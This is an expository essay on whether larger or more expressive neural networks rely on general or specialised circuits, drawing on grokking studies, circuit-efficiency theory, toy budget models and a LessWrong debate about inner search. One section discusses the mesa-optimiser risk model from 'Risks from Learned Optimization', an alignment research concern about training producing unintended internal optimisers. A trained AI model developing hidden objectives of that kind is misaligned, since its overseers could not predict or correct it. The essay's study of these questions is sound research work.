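# Do more expressive neural networks favour general or specialised circuits?

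## The question and the terms it depends on

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on a set of examples. Training does not specify how the network should arrive at its answers, so two networks with the same loss can work differently inside. One may use a single procedure for many tasks, while the other uses a separate procedure for each. Nobody yet knows whether larger or more powerful networks rely more on shared procedures or more on separate ones.

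For example, suppose a network has to add pairs of whole numbers below 100. It could store a table of all 10,000 answers, or it could store the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. Both methods get every sum right, but only the second also works for three-digit numbers. However, if only five different sums ever come up, storing five answers takes less machinery than learning to carry.

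Hewitt, Thomas and colleagues raised the same issue for real systems in the interpretability chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could add small numbers after seeing a few examples. They asked whether it used the same mechanism for every pair, whether that mechanism was addition or only something correlated with it, and whether the model reused it for sums in word problems. They described a spectrum from "one model", where a limited set of mechanisms serves all tasks, to "many models", where the network amounts to a collection of independent experts. They guessed, without measurements to support it, that GPT-3's parameters for arithmetic had little to do with its parameters for translating English into French.

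### Circuits and capabilities

A circuit is a part of a trained network that carries out an identifiable computation. A general circuit helps with many tasks or inputs, including ones not in the training data. A specialised circuit helps with one task or a narrow set of inputs, and in the extreme case it memorises single examples. Generality is a matter of degree, and a network can use both kinds of circuit to produce one answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters, had to name the opposite of a word in several languages. Some of its neurons (the single units of a network) tracked the word's meaning regardless of language, and these were in the early and middle layers. Others tracked the language of the prompt and were most common in the final layers.

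Finding several distinct circuits is weak evidence of specialisation unless someone has also tested whether each circuit works on the others' inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits from five language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using inputs from different frequency bands. For subject-verb agreement, the circuits differed in structure from band to band, but the connections found for one band mostly worked for the others too. This suggests that the circuits share one mechanism, though a researcher who compared only their structure would have reported several specialised circuits.

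A capability is something a model can be observed to do, whichever circuits produce it. Good test scores do not show whether those circuits are general or specialised. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 counted much less accurately when the right answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100. The accuracy of a pure counting procedure would not depend on how common the number was. An observer could also make the opposite mistake, crediting a model with two capabilities when it uses one circuit to pass two tests that look unrelated.

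### Expressivity, cost and efficiency

Expressivity is the range of functions a network can represent. It increases with more width (neurons per layer), more depth (layers), more parameters or more powerful operations. Capacity is the part of expressivity that concerns how much a network can store or represent at once, and it grows mainly with the number of parameters. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that GPT-family models hold about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) found about 0.785 bits per parameter for small networks trained on random labels. The parameter count is therefore only a rough guide to capacity, which also depends on the architecture and how the network is trained.

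Three more terms describe the pressures on circuits:

- Weight decay is a penalty that training adds to the loss and that grows with the parameter norm, the overall size of the weights. It favours circuits that do their work with less parameter norm.
- Interference is the damage that training updates for one task do to what the network has learned for another. It arises because the two tasks use some of the same weights.
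- Superposition is the representation of more features than there are neurons, where a feature is some property of the input that the network keeps track of. The features get overlapping directions, which saves room but makes each one less clean to read off.

With these in hand it is possible to say what a "better bargain" is. The relative efficiency of general circuits is the loss reduction they give per unit of some named resource, divided by what specialised circuits give per unit of the same resource:

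$$R = \frac{\Delta L_{\text{general}} / c_{\text{general}}}{\Delta L_{\text{specialised}} / c_{\text{specialised}}}$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the loss reduction and $c$ is the amount of the resource used. When $R$ is above 1, general circuits reduce loss more per unit of the resource than specialised ones. A crossover point is a level of expressivity, data or task diversity at which $R$ passes through 1. The question is whether $R$ rises or falls as networks become more expressive.

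The formula can give different results for the loss on training examples and the loss on new ones. A complete table of the training sums does as well on those sums as a rule for adding, so training favours the rule only if it needs fewer resources or is easier to reach. On sums outside the table, the table doesn't reduce the loss at all, so the ratio has no finite value. The loss on training examples shapes the network, but general circuits are of interest mostly because of how they perform on new examples.

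Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, worked out the fullest small-scale version of this idea. Their resource is parameter norm, and they call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits (the scores behind a network's prediction) from little norm. A memorising circuit has to change for nearly every new training example, so it gets less efficient as the dataset grows, while a generalising circuit already handles the new examples and stays as efficient as it was. There is therefore a crossover point, a dataset size above which the generalising circuit is more efficient. Their argument doesn't cover how the relative efficiency of the two circuits changes when the dataset stays fixed and the network grows.

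### Several questions in one

"Do more expressive networks favour general circuits?" can mean a dozen different things, and the answers need not agree.

A more expressive network can mean a wider or deeper one. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) attributes the benefits of width and depth to different causes. According to the paper, width lowers loss because features overlap less in superposition, while depth lowers it because layers with similar functions average out each other's errors. If this is right, we may learn little about depth from a result about width. Expressivity can also mean the class of functions an architecture can compute. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses this sense when it compares a hybrid design with the transformer, the standard architecture of language models.

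A network also may not learn everything it can represent. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different widths on a mixture of tasks, each of which even the smaller networks could learn. The smaller networks still did badly on the rare and complex tasks, because the common and simple tasks took up their neurons. Added width helped by changing what the networks learned, although the smaller networks could already represent a solution to each neglected task.

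Efficiency, too, can mean several things: fewer parameters, a smaller parameter norm, fewer training examples or less computing time. The table of sums uses many parameters but gives its answer in one step, while the carrying rule uses few parameters but takes several steps, and more for longer numbers. A general circuit can easily use fewer parameters than a specialised one but more computing time, so we can't really test a claim about efficiency without knowing which resource it refers to.

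"Favours" may mean that a circuit is more efficient, that training finds it sooner, or that it takes up a larger share of the network. The first two can conflict. In the account of Varma and colleagues, the generalising circuit is more efficient, because it needs a smaller parameter norm, but it is slower to learn. To study the effect of network size, Song and Ye trained small transformers on modular division (division in which the numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock) and separately timed how long networks of the same sizes took to memorise random answers. On a fixed dataset, both memorising and generalising got faster with size over most of the range, but at first memorising sped up more. Somewhat larger networks therefore tended to memorise before they generalised, while smaller ones generalised without delay. Size favoured memorising here if "favours" refers to which circuit comes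 first, but may not have if it refers to what the network can do at the end of training, since the larger networks also went on to generalise.

Reading "favour" as a share of the network's circuits is the reading that most easily misleads, because the number of circuits of one kind can grow while their share shrinks. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted neurons that recur, with matching activity, in independently trained networks. In language models, the number of these neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a network with fifty times as many neurons has about ten times as many recurring ones, so their share falls to about a fifth of what it was. This is not a direct count of general circuits, because a neuron that recurs in many networks is not necessarily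 useful for many tasks. But the same arithmetic would apply to general circuits, so a larger network could contain more of them than a smaller one and still devote most of its added capacity to specialised ones.

### The reasons on each side

Larger networks might favour general circuits for two reasons. First, a shared procedure may need a minimum number of parts, so that only networks above some size can represent it. Once a network has the procedure, every task that uses it shares those parts, so the network needs fewer parts per task. Second, larger networks have less interference, which should make it easier for many tasks to rely on the same parts without disrupting one another.

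Greater expressiveness could also favour specialised circuits. A network with spare capacity does not have to compress its examples into a rule, and it has room for rare tasks that a smaller network would leave out. Training may also find separate circuits more easily, since each lowers the loss by itself, while a shared procedure may barely lower it until most of the procedure is in place.

Several of these points can support either side, so they can't simply be tallied. Huang and colleagues found less interference in larger networks, but the reduction allowed those networks to retain rare tasks, as the case for specialised circuits predicts. The point about spare capacity depends on the amount of data. Morris and colleagues observed that language models memorised until their capacity was full and only then began to generalise, so a network that grows along with its dataset may never have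 capacity to spare. Some of Song and Ye's networks also generalised straight away, even though they had room to memorise the whole training set. A post on the forum LessWrong, *is there a sound argument for generality in ai*, notes that the argument from shared cost assumes one general system takes fewer resources to maintain than all the narrow ones together, and asks whether anyone could build a mathematical cost model to check.

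### Why the answer matters

The answer affects how well developers can predict what a larger model will do. They can forecast its overall loss fairly well, but *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* points out that specific capabilities are much harder to forecast. If growth mainly strengthens general circuits, developers can learn a good deal about how a model will handle unfamiliar tasks by testing it on familiar ones, and an improvement in one area should often carry over to others. If growth mainly adds specialised circuits, a model can improve on every test its developers run and still be unreliable on tasks just outside those tests. Developers would then have to try the model on a new task to find out how it behaves. The answer also matters for research into how models work internally, because an explanation of one behaviour helps explain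 another only to the extent that the two share a mechanism.

No known study settles the question. In 2024, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* listed as a key unknown whether the proportion of representations that different networks share rises or falls with scale. Dravid and colleagues have since given an answer for single neurons, but they asked about recurrence, and their method misses computations spread over many neurons. *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review from August 2026, looked for controlled studies that scale up a general model and a specialised architecture together and measure the gap between them. It found none in either direction. Such studies would compare whole models, and comparing circuits inside a single network is harder still. The review also warns that the gap need not move steadily in one direction as models grow,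 even if each model's loss does. The same could be true of $R$, in which case there would be more than one crossover point.

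## Splitting a fixed budget between a general procedure and stored answers

Suppose a network has a fixed amount of capacity and 100 tasks to learn. A specialised circuit uses 10 units of capacity per task. A general circuit uses 300 units, plus 2 more for each task it handles, because even a shared procedure needs some information about each task. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Below 300 units, only specialised circuits fit. Just above 300, the general circuit fits but leaves little room for the tasks themselves. At 320 units it handles 10 tasks, while specialised circuits would handle 32. The two are level at 375 units, where each handles 37.5 tasks (counting half a task as half done). Above 375, the general circuit handles more tasks, because each further task requires only 2 units instead of 10. Its advantage is largest at 500 units, where it handles all 100 tasks and specialised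 circuits handle 50. The advantage then shrinks as specialised circuits add a task for every 10 units, and it disappears at 1,000 units, where they also handle all 100.

It falls only because the tasks run out. With unlimited tasks, the general circuit's coverage divided by the specialised circuits' coverage at a budget of $b$ units is

$$\frac{(b-300)/2}{b/10} = 5\left(1-\frac{300}{b}\right)$$

This ratio keeps rising with $b$ and approaches five to one, which is just the ratio of the two costs per task.

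| Budget (units) | Ratio with 100 tasks | Ratio with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 375 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 750 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 3,000 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

With 1,000 tasks, the ratio would peak at about 4.3, at a budget of 2,300 units. With 30 tasks, the general circuit would never have an advantage, because specialised circuits could handle all 30 on a budget too small to fit the general one. The general circuit's advantage therefore depends heavily on whether the number of tasks grows with the network.

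The ratio in the table compares coverage, which is not quite the same as the relative efficiency $R$. However large the network, the general circuit needs 500 units for all 100 tasks and specialised circuits need 1,000. If every task reduces the loss by the same amount, $R$ stays at 2 once all the tasks fit. Above 1,000 units, either solution fits, so the budget no longer forces a choice between them. Which one the network learns then depends on other factors, such as a penalty on parameter norm or the order in which training finds the circuits.

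The calculation so far treats a more expressive network as a larger one. More powerful operations would instead change how many units each circuit needs. If a new operation reduced the units needed to build the general circuit from 300 to 100, the crossover point would fall from 375 units to 125. If it halved the size of specialised circuits to 5 units a task, they would handle all 100 tasks with 500 units, the same number the general circuit needs, and the general circuit would never be ahead.

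### A learned optimiser on a limited budget

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) model a similar trade-off in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They were concerned that training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser. An optimiser searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on some objective represented inside it. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves, unlike a table of good moves, is an optimiser. An optimiser that works in many environments is a general circuit, while adjustments that help in only one environment are specialised circuits. But some general circuits, such as the carrying rule for addition, don't search for anything.

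The model measures optimisation power in bits. One bit halves the set of candidate policies (ways of choosing what to do), so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. The other quantities are:

- $P$, the optimisation power that training applies, roughly proportional to the number of training steps;
- $N$, the number of environment instances, each of which needs a completely different policy;
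- $x$, the optimisation power that the learned optimiser itself applies in whichever instance it meets;
- $f(x)$, the part of $P$ that training has to spend to produce such an optimiser.

Training spends the remaining $P - f(x)$ bits on tuning the policy directly, and has to divide them among the $N$ instances. The learned optimiser can direct all of its $x$ bits at the instance in front of it. If training arrives at the split that gives the best guaranteed performance, then

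$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \qquad f(x) \le P$$

As $N$ grows, tuning contributes less to each instance, while the optimiser contributes as much as before. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that training on diverse environments favours learned optimisers. They compare this with evolution, whose optimisation was spread over a huge range of situations. The policies that evolution tuned directly, such as those of plants, stayed simple, while animals with nervous systems could work out what to do as situations arose.

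Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and at least two of them favour the optimiser. The first is that the instances have nothing in common, so tuning for one never helps with another. In practice, a good heuristic often works in many situations. The second is that the amount of the budget needed to build an optimiser doesn't depend on $N$. They defend this by arguing that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks the same everywhere, though they concede that the independence won't be complete. The dependence may be substantial, because fast search usually relies on knowledge of the particular problem, and more varied problems require more of that knowledge.

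The model says what happens as environments become more diverse. It can also show what happens when $N$ stays fixed and $P$ grows, but the derivation and numbers that follow are an extension and do not appear in the 2019 paper. The result depends on the shape of $f$. Suppose first that each extra bit of optimiser costs more than the last, so that $f$ is convex. It pays to keep improving the optimiser until the next bit would cost as much as tuning all $N$ instances by one bit:

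$$f'(x) = N$$

$P$ doesn't appear in this condition. Once the budget is large enough for the best optimiser, that optimiser stays the same size, and the rest of the budget goes into tuning.

If $f(x) = x^2$ and $N = 20$, tuning every instance by one bit uses 20 units of the budget. The optimiser's tenth bit uses 19 units and its eleventh would use 21, so the best $x$ is 10, which uses 100 units in total. That is 100% of the budget at $P = 100$, 25% at $P = 400$ and 10% at $P = 1{,}000$. The optimiser still helps at the larger budgets. At $P = 400$, the best split gives 25 bits per instance, compared with 20 if the whole budget goes to either tuning or the optimiser. But the optimiser's share keeps shrinking as the budget grows unless the environment also becomes more varied. With $N = 40$, the best optimiser uses 400 units, so $N$ would have to double each time $P$ quadrupled for the share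 to hold steady.

The result reverses if each extra bit uses less of the budget than the one before. With $f(x) = 100\sqrt{x}$ and $N = 20$, putting the whole budget into tuning gives $P/20$ bits per instance, and putting it all into the optimiser gives $(P/100)^2$. These are equal at $P = 500$, and any split does worse than the better of these two options. The general share is zero below 500 and 100% above it. The effect is the same if the optimiser uses a large part of the budget to get started and little for each bit after that, as in the case of unlimited tasks above. Hubinger and colleagues don't specify the shape of $f$, so their model doesn't determine whether the general share rises or falls as $P$ grows.

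$P$ is optimisation power, not expressivity, so a bigger network trained for the same number of steps has roughly the same $P$. Expressivity could enter the model in two other places. First, it could raise the maximum $x$, which Hubinger and colleagues note is limited by the computing power available to the learned algorithm. In the example with $f(x) = x^2$ and $P = 400$, a network limited to $x = 5$ would use 25 bits, about 6% of the budget, on its optimiser. A network that could reach the best value, $x = 10$, would use 25%, and a higher limit would make no difference. Second, a more expressive network might need fewer bits to produce an optimiser. If $f$ were half as large for every $x$, the best $x$ would double to 20, and the total used on the optimiser would double to 200 bits.

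### Room for an algorithm and pressure to compress

Hubinger and colleagues discuss expressivity as "model capacity", meaning the range of algorithms that training can find. A wider range is more likely to include an optimiser, assuming that training favours optimisers to some degree. They expect recurrent networks, which feed their own results back in as inputs, to be more likely to produce optimisers than designs with less varied computation. Their argument is about which operations a network has available, so a model that learns each output separately, like a table, can never be an optimiser, however large it is.

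Hubinger and colleagues also describe an effect in the opposite direction. A model's size puts a hard limit on the complexity of what it can represent, and training pushes for the best performance within that limit, which favours compressed policies. This pressure would be weaker in a larger model. They don't estimate which of the two effects is larger.

Weight penalties and shared weights, like limited size, put pressure on a network to compress, and neural networks seem to be biased towards simple functions even without an explicit penalty. Hubinger and colleagues argue that an optimiser is a highly compressed version of the policy it produces. For a long and complicated maze, a method for solving mazes is shorter to describe than a list of every turn. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, training on a single maze could produce a solver for all mazes. The argument applies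 only where the data has some regularity, and they say that a classifier trained on random noise would probably not benefit from compression. They add that an optimiser, like other shared procedures, may be hard for training to reach in small steps.

More recent work suggests that networks compress even when they have capacity to spare. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that adding parameters strengthens the bias towards compressed solutions. It cites a finding that larger models had fewer effective parameters after training, which means roughly that the loss was sensitive to changes in the weights along fewer directions. It also cites evidence that larger language models generate sequences with lower Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces them). These results are a real problem for the claim that spare capacity leads to memorising,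 but they are weaker evidence for general circuits, because both measurements concern a network or its outputs as a whole. A network could be compressible because it relies mostly on one rule, or because it contains many specialised circuits that are each very simple.

Compression can even favour the narrower solution. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest two-part message that describes a rule and then the data given that rule. With little data, the shortest message uses a simple shortcut that happens to work on the examples. A more complex feature shortens the message only when it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the rule. If it adds 300 bits to the rule and saves half a bit per example (numbers invented here), the two balance at 600 examples, and beyond that the complex feature gives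 the shorter message. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks moved through the same sequence of solutions as optimal compressors would. The trade-off is the same as in the 100-task illustration, with examples in place of tasks. However, their prediction is about changing the amount of data, so it doesn't cover what a larger network would do with the same data.

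### The cost of running a search

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) objects to the compression argument on the grounds that a short program can take a very long time to run. He argues that Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time and memory, whereas a neural network has a fixed amount of both. His extreme example is sorting a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order, which is probably the shortest sorting program but is far too slow to use.

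Human programmers prefer short programs because their own time is limited, and Vendrov thinks this leads them to overestimate how often search will appear in trained networks. Gradient descent instead adjusts the weights to give the best approximate answer within fixed limits, say 50 sequential steps of computation, 100 million multiplications per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Search would use up computation that could otherwise run a better policy, so the trained network might well be a loose bundle of heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues had also expected penalties on running time to favour heuristics worked out in advance over optimisers.

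Vendrov argued only against search, meaning a process that evaluates many candidates before returning the best, and left open that training might favour other general mechanisms. He also expected search to appear where there are few regularities to exploit, as when an agent must solve randomly generated mazes. His computing budget covers a single pass through a network. Language models that write out long chains of reasoning run many passes before they answer, so a search spread over those passes doesn't have to fit within one.

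John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) replied in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that critics pictured search too crudely. He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any problem from a broad range and returns a plan that solves it. An efficient version can break a problem into subproblems and produce heuristics by ignoring some of the constraints, instead of listing and testing whole plans. For example, if you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line, and its length is a useful guide when you put the walls back. The same method works on many problems. A planner can also use the same search process on each subproblem, which is another reason to have one process that accepts different goals.

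He also defended the argument from compactness. If a policy needs fewer parameters, the rest can take any value, so more settings of the network implement that policy and training is more likely to find one. A network that has to perform well on varied problems should then end up with a few general pieces instead of many specialised ones. He wrote that this holds only if the architecture is expressive enough and the environment varies enough. Expressivity is therefore a threshold in his argument, which does not imply that a network well above the threshold would rely more on general pieces than one just above it.

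Vendrov partly agreed in a comment on johnswentworth's post. He called the argument about general-purpose ways of generating heuristics strong, and said he had become substantially more inclined to expect search inside trained networks. He thought the argument from subproblems applied only to recurrent networks, and so not to transformers. He still rejected the argument from compactness. In his view, overparameterised networks generalise because gradient descent with weight decay finds weights with a low norm, which is not the same as a short description. He argued that if most parameters were free to vary, it should be possible to train a network with a tenth or a hundredth as many parameters to copy GPT-3, but he said that in practice performance dropped badly after about a twofold reduction.

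Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, answered that having half the directions free would already be a lot. The free directions also don't have to line up with individual parameters, so a researcher might not be able to delete one parameter for each free direction. Bushnaq also had some mathematics suggesting that low norm and short description might be closely related, and Vendrov agreed that this would change his mind if it held up.

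It matters which of them is right, because researchers can measure the norm of a network's weights, but no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

Some of the disagreement was about the definition of search. In the comments on Vendrov's post, a critic said that AlphaZero's policy network, the part of the game-playing system that proposes moves without looking ahead, was clearly performing search. Vendrov doubted this, and agreed that they were probably using different definitions. Under the broad definition, a set of widely useful heuristics plus a way of combining them might count as search, and Vendrov's objection would not apply to general circuits of that kind.

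### Is general intelligence compact?

The 100-task illustration assumes that a general circuit exists and that it needs only 2 units of extra information per task. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay presented as exploratory and unconfident, questions such assumptions and contrasts two hypotheses. The compact hypothesis is that a single algorithm can work efficiently across most real problems. The ensemble hypothesis is that efficient general problem-solving always consists of many narrow optimisers, with something to select, generate and coordinate them. Improvements in one domain would carry over to others under the compact hypothesis, but mostly not under the ensemble hypothesis.

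The essay leans towards the ensemble hypothesis, mainly because of evidence from the human brain. People with damage to one region of the visual cortex can lose the ability to tell faces apart while still recognising objects, and a much rarer condition impairs object recognition but spares face recognition. Six-month-old infants distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. People who practise chess or the piano may develop dedicated circuits for those skills. The essay argues that the brain wouldn't need so much specialised circuitry if it had an efficient general procedure for recognising things.

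However, specialised regions could come from a general learning process. The essay mentions that in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes a popular view in computational neuroscience that one learning algorithm accounts for much of what the brain does, and traces this view to Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple and uniform architecture. The essay also concedes that evolution may have been unable to get from an ensemble to a compact design, even if the compact design was better.

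The essay's other argument comes from the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem of certain kinds. The essay accepts the usual reply that real problems have structure, which a method can exploit to beat the average. But it suggests that structure comes in degrees, and that less of it would mean less scope for a compact algorithm. A commenter doubted that the amount of structure and the scope for a compact algorithm are linked in this way. For example, a flat plain with a hundred tall spikes has plenty of structure, but exploiting it requires finding each spike and dealing with it separately.

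The same commenter proposed a third possibility, a general process that builds special-purpose procedures as needed. The essay's author replied that this was mostly what the ensemble hypothesis meant. But the commenter expected improvements to the general process to help everywhere, while the author expected them to make new domains quicker to learn without improving accuracy in the old ones. The commenter also pointed out that even a single universal process needs specific knowledge, such as which arrangements of chess pieces are dangerous, and that this knowledge won't help with Go.

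The 2 units per task represent that knowledge. If it took 8 units, the general circuit would need 1,100 units for 100 tasks and would never get ahead of specialised circuits at that number of tasks. Even with unlimited tasks, its advantage would stay below 1.25 to one. The third possibility is also different in a neural network, because training is already a general process that builds specialised procedures. A network used only on familiar tasks could store just the procedures that training built. It would need a general procedure mainly for tasks that first appear after training.

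## Memorising and generalising circuits in small trained networks

The 100-task illustration assumed the resources each kind of circuit needs. Researchers can measure these in very small networks trained on arithmetic, because they know the general rule and can tell when a network is using it. Most of this work concerns grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, with no change in the data, begins to get new examples right.

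The usual task is modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to output their sum, which wraps around to 0 at 113. It trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs, and researchers test it on the rest. In one run that Varma and colleagues describe, a small transformer had all its training pairs right by step 200, but its loss on the test pairs had risen. The test loss didn't begin to fall until about step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

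Researchers also know how the network works at the end of such a run. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that it represents each number as an angle, adds the angles, and checks how well each possible answer fits the result. The logit for a possible answer $c$ is

$$o^c = \sum_k \cos\big(\omega_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where each $\omega_k$ is a whole multiple of $2\pi/113$ and the sum covers a few such frequencies. When $c$ is correct, every cosine equals 1. When it is wrong, some of the cosines are much smaller, so the total is lower. Nothing in the formula depends on which pairs the network trained on, so it works on all 12,769. Nanda and colleagues also found that this circuit grows gradually and is already forming while test accuracy is still poor.

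### Efficiency as logits per unit of norm

A network that has every training example right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, which means raising the logit of the right answer. Larger logits normally require larger weights, and weight decay penalises those. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{examples}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}P^2$$

where $P$ is the parameter norm and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the weight decay. Training settles where the two terms balance. If the network contains two circuits that both give the right answers, training can lower the total by strengthening the one that produces more logit per unit of norm and weakening the other. Varma and colleagues argue that this is what happens in the second half of a grokking run.

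On their account, three conditions are enough for grokking: one circuit generalises and the other doesn't, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and it is slower to learn. They checked this with a simulation that replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables, setting by hand how much norm each table needed and how fast it learned. With all three conditions in place, test loss fell later than training loss. When the generalising table needed more norm than the memorising one, the generalising table never grew. When the two tables learned at the same speed, test loss and training loss fell together.

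Whether the generalising or the memorising circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the dataset. The memorising circuit needs a larger parameter norm as the dataset grows, while the norm the generalising circuit needs does not increase.

Some invented numbers show how this leads to a crossover. Suppose that each memorised example adds 1 to the square of the parameter norm, so that memorising $D$ examples takes a norm of $\sqrt{D}$, and that the generalising circuit needs a norm of 30 to produce the same logits. The relative efficiency, with logits in place of loss reduction, is then

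$$R = \frac{\sqrt{D}}{30}$$

$R$ is 0.67 at 400 examples, 1 at 900 and 1.67 at 2,500. The critical dataset size is the size at which $R$ equals 1, here 900 examples. Since $\alpha$ does not appear in $R$, stronger weight decay may speed up the change from one circuit to the other but should not move the critical size.

### Testing the account

Varma and colleagues measured the memorising and generalising circuits separately by training networks that contained only one of them. They trained the memorising networks on pairs with random answers, which follow no rule. They trained the generalising networks on large datasets and checked that the trigonometric formula accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. The memorising networks needed more norm to produce a given logit on larger datasets, while the generalising networks needed the same amount at every dataset size. The results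 varied a good deal with the random starting weights, and some memorising circuits were more efficient than the generalising ones.

In a second test, Varma and colleagues trained a network on all the pairs until it had learned the rule, then continued training on a small subset. If the subset is below the critical size, memorising it takes less norm than keeping the rule, so the network should lose the rule. It did, and they call this ungrokking. Test accuracy fell from near-perfect to near zero within a narrow range of subset sizes, and the range was almost the same for every strength of weight decay. They also saw ungrokking on nine other tasks, and for most of those weight decay again made no difference to the transition point. This is probably the best evidence for the account, because the network already had the rule and the rule still fitted every remaining example. The failure to generalise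 therefore can't be explained by the subset containing too little information to find the rule.

If the two circuits are about equally efficient, training might produce a mixture of them, with middling test accuracy. The theory allows this but doesn't require it. Varma and colleagues looked for such mixtures in 200 runs, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six runs ended with clear "semi-grokking", and one that they show in detail reached 83% test accuracy. Few such runs would be expected, because they deliberately chose sizes somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. At those sizes, the circuits would be balanced only if a run happened to have an unusually good memorising circuit or an unusually poor generalising one. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs (passes through the training data) before they generalised completely.

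The same experiments show that the critical size depends on where the network starts. Networks that started with the rule kept about 70% test accuracy on 800 to 1,000 examples, whereas a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 for the same accuracy. Relative efficiency therefore can't be the only factor. Varma and colleagues accept that the critical size is an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

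### What later work has changed

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of networks with about 12,000 parameters trained from many random starts, again found a threshold in how much of the task the training data cover. It describes the critical dataset size as the mechanism behind that threshold. This agreement is only partial support, because a data threshold does not by itself show how efficient either circuit is, and in at least one rival account of grokking, generalisation also depends on the size of the training set.

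Parameter norm is the part of the account most in doubt. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) trained networks on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay, and they grokked even though their norm rose throughout training. The paper concludes that generalising solutions need not have a smaller norm and that a falling norm isn't necessary for grokking. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) cites a similar finding that norm alone can't explain grokking, and a suggestion that activation sparsity and weight entropy track generalisation more closely.

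These results refute the idea that grokking requires the norm to fall, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that generalising circuits are more efficient. Efficiency is logit per unit of norm. Without weight decay, nothing stops training from scaling up the logits indefinitely, so the total norm can rise even if the network is switching to a more efficient circuit. Refuting the efficiency claim would require comparing the norms at equal logits. Varma and colleagues named the reliance on weight decay as the biggest limitation of their explanation. They speculated that something else in gradient descent favours generalising circuits in the same way, and that weight decay adds to this effect. If so, parameter norm is only part of what determines which circuits training favours, and an estimate of $R$ based on norm could be off by an unknown amount.

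More data also does not always make generalisation faster, even where it makes the general circuit relatively more efficient. Earlier studies often found that networks generalised faster as the dataset grew beyond the critical size. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) examines whether this trend continues and which dataset size makes networks generalise soonest. It cites experiments on parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of ones) in which networks generalised from smaller datasets but failed to learn from a larger one in the time allowed.

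*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) questions whether the late jump in accuracy marks the arrival of a new circuit. It studied transformers that answer questions by combining two facts, such as naming the birthplace of a book's author. The author is the "bridge" between the facts, and the study checked whether the network's middle layers identified it. In the run it describes, the network had fitted its training data by about 100,000 steps but was still learning to use the bridge to reach the final answer until after a million. Networks followed the same path through the bridge whether or not they had grokked. The study concludes that a network with the generalising circuit has not suddenly acquired a general way of reasoning. That fits with the gradual growth Nanda and colleagues saw on modular addition, and it means that the timing of the jump does not reliably show when a general circuit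 forms.

### How the critical dataset size moves as the network grows

Varma and colleagues worked with one network size. In the invented example above, the critical size is

$$D_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P_{\text{gen}}^2}{q}$$

where $P_{\text{gen}}$ is the norm the generalising circuit needs and $q$ is the squared norm that each memorised example adds. A wider network might lower either one. If it reduced $P_{\text{gen}}$ from 30 to 25, the critical size would fall from 900 to 625. If it halved $q$, the critical size would rise to 1,800. The formula therefore gives no reason to expect one direction over the other, and the answer has to come from experiments.

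On modular addition, the critical size falls as networks get wider. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers of seven widths between 32 and 64 on datasets of 2,000 to 4,000 pairs, with 11 random starts for each combination. Every network quickly memorised its training data. Networks of width 32 needed about 4,000 pairs to reach near-perfect test accuracy, while those of width 64 needed about 3,000, and the widths in between followed the same trend. They attribute this to memorising becoming less efficient relative to generalising in larger networks. In the formula, $P_{\text{gen}}^2/q$ would have fallen by a quarter.

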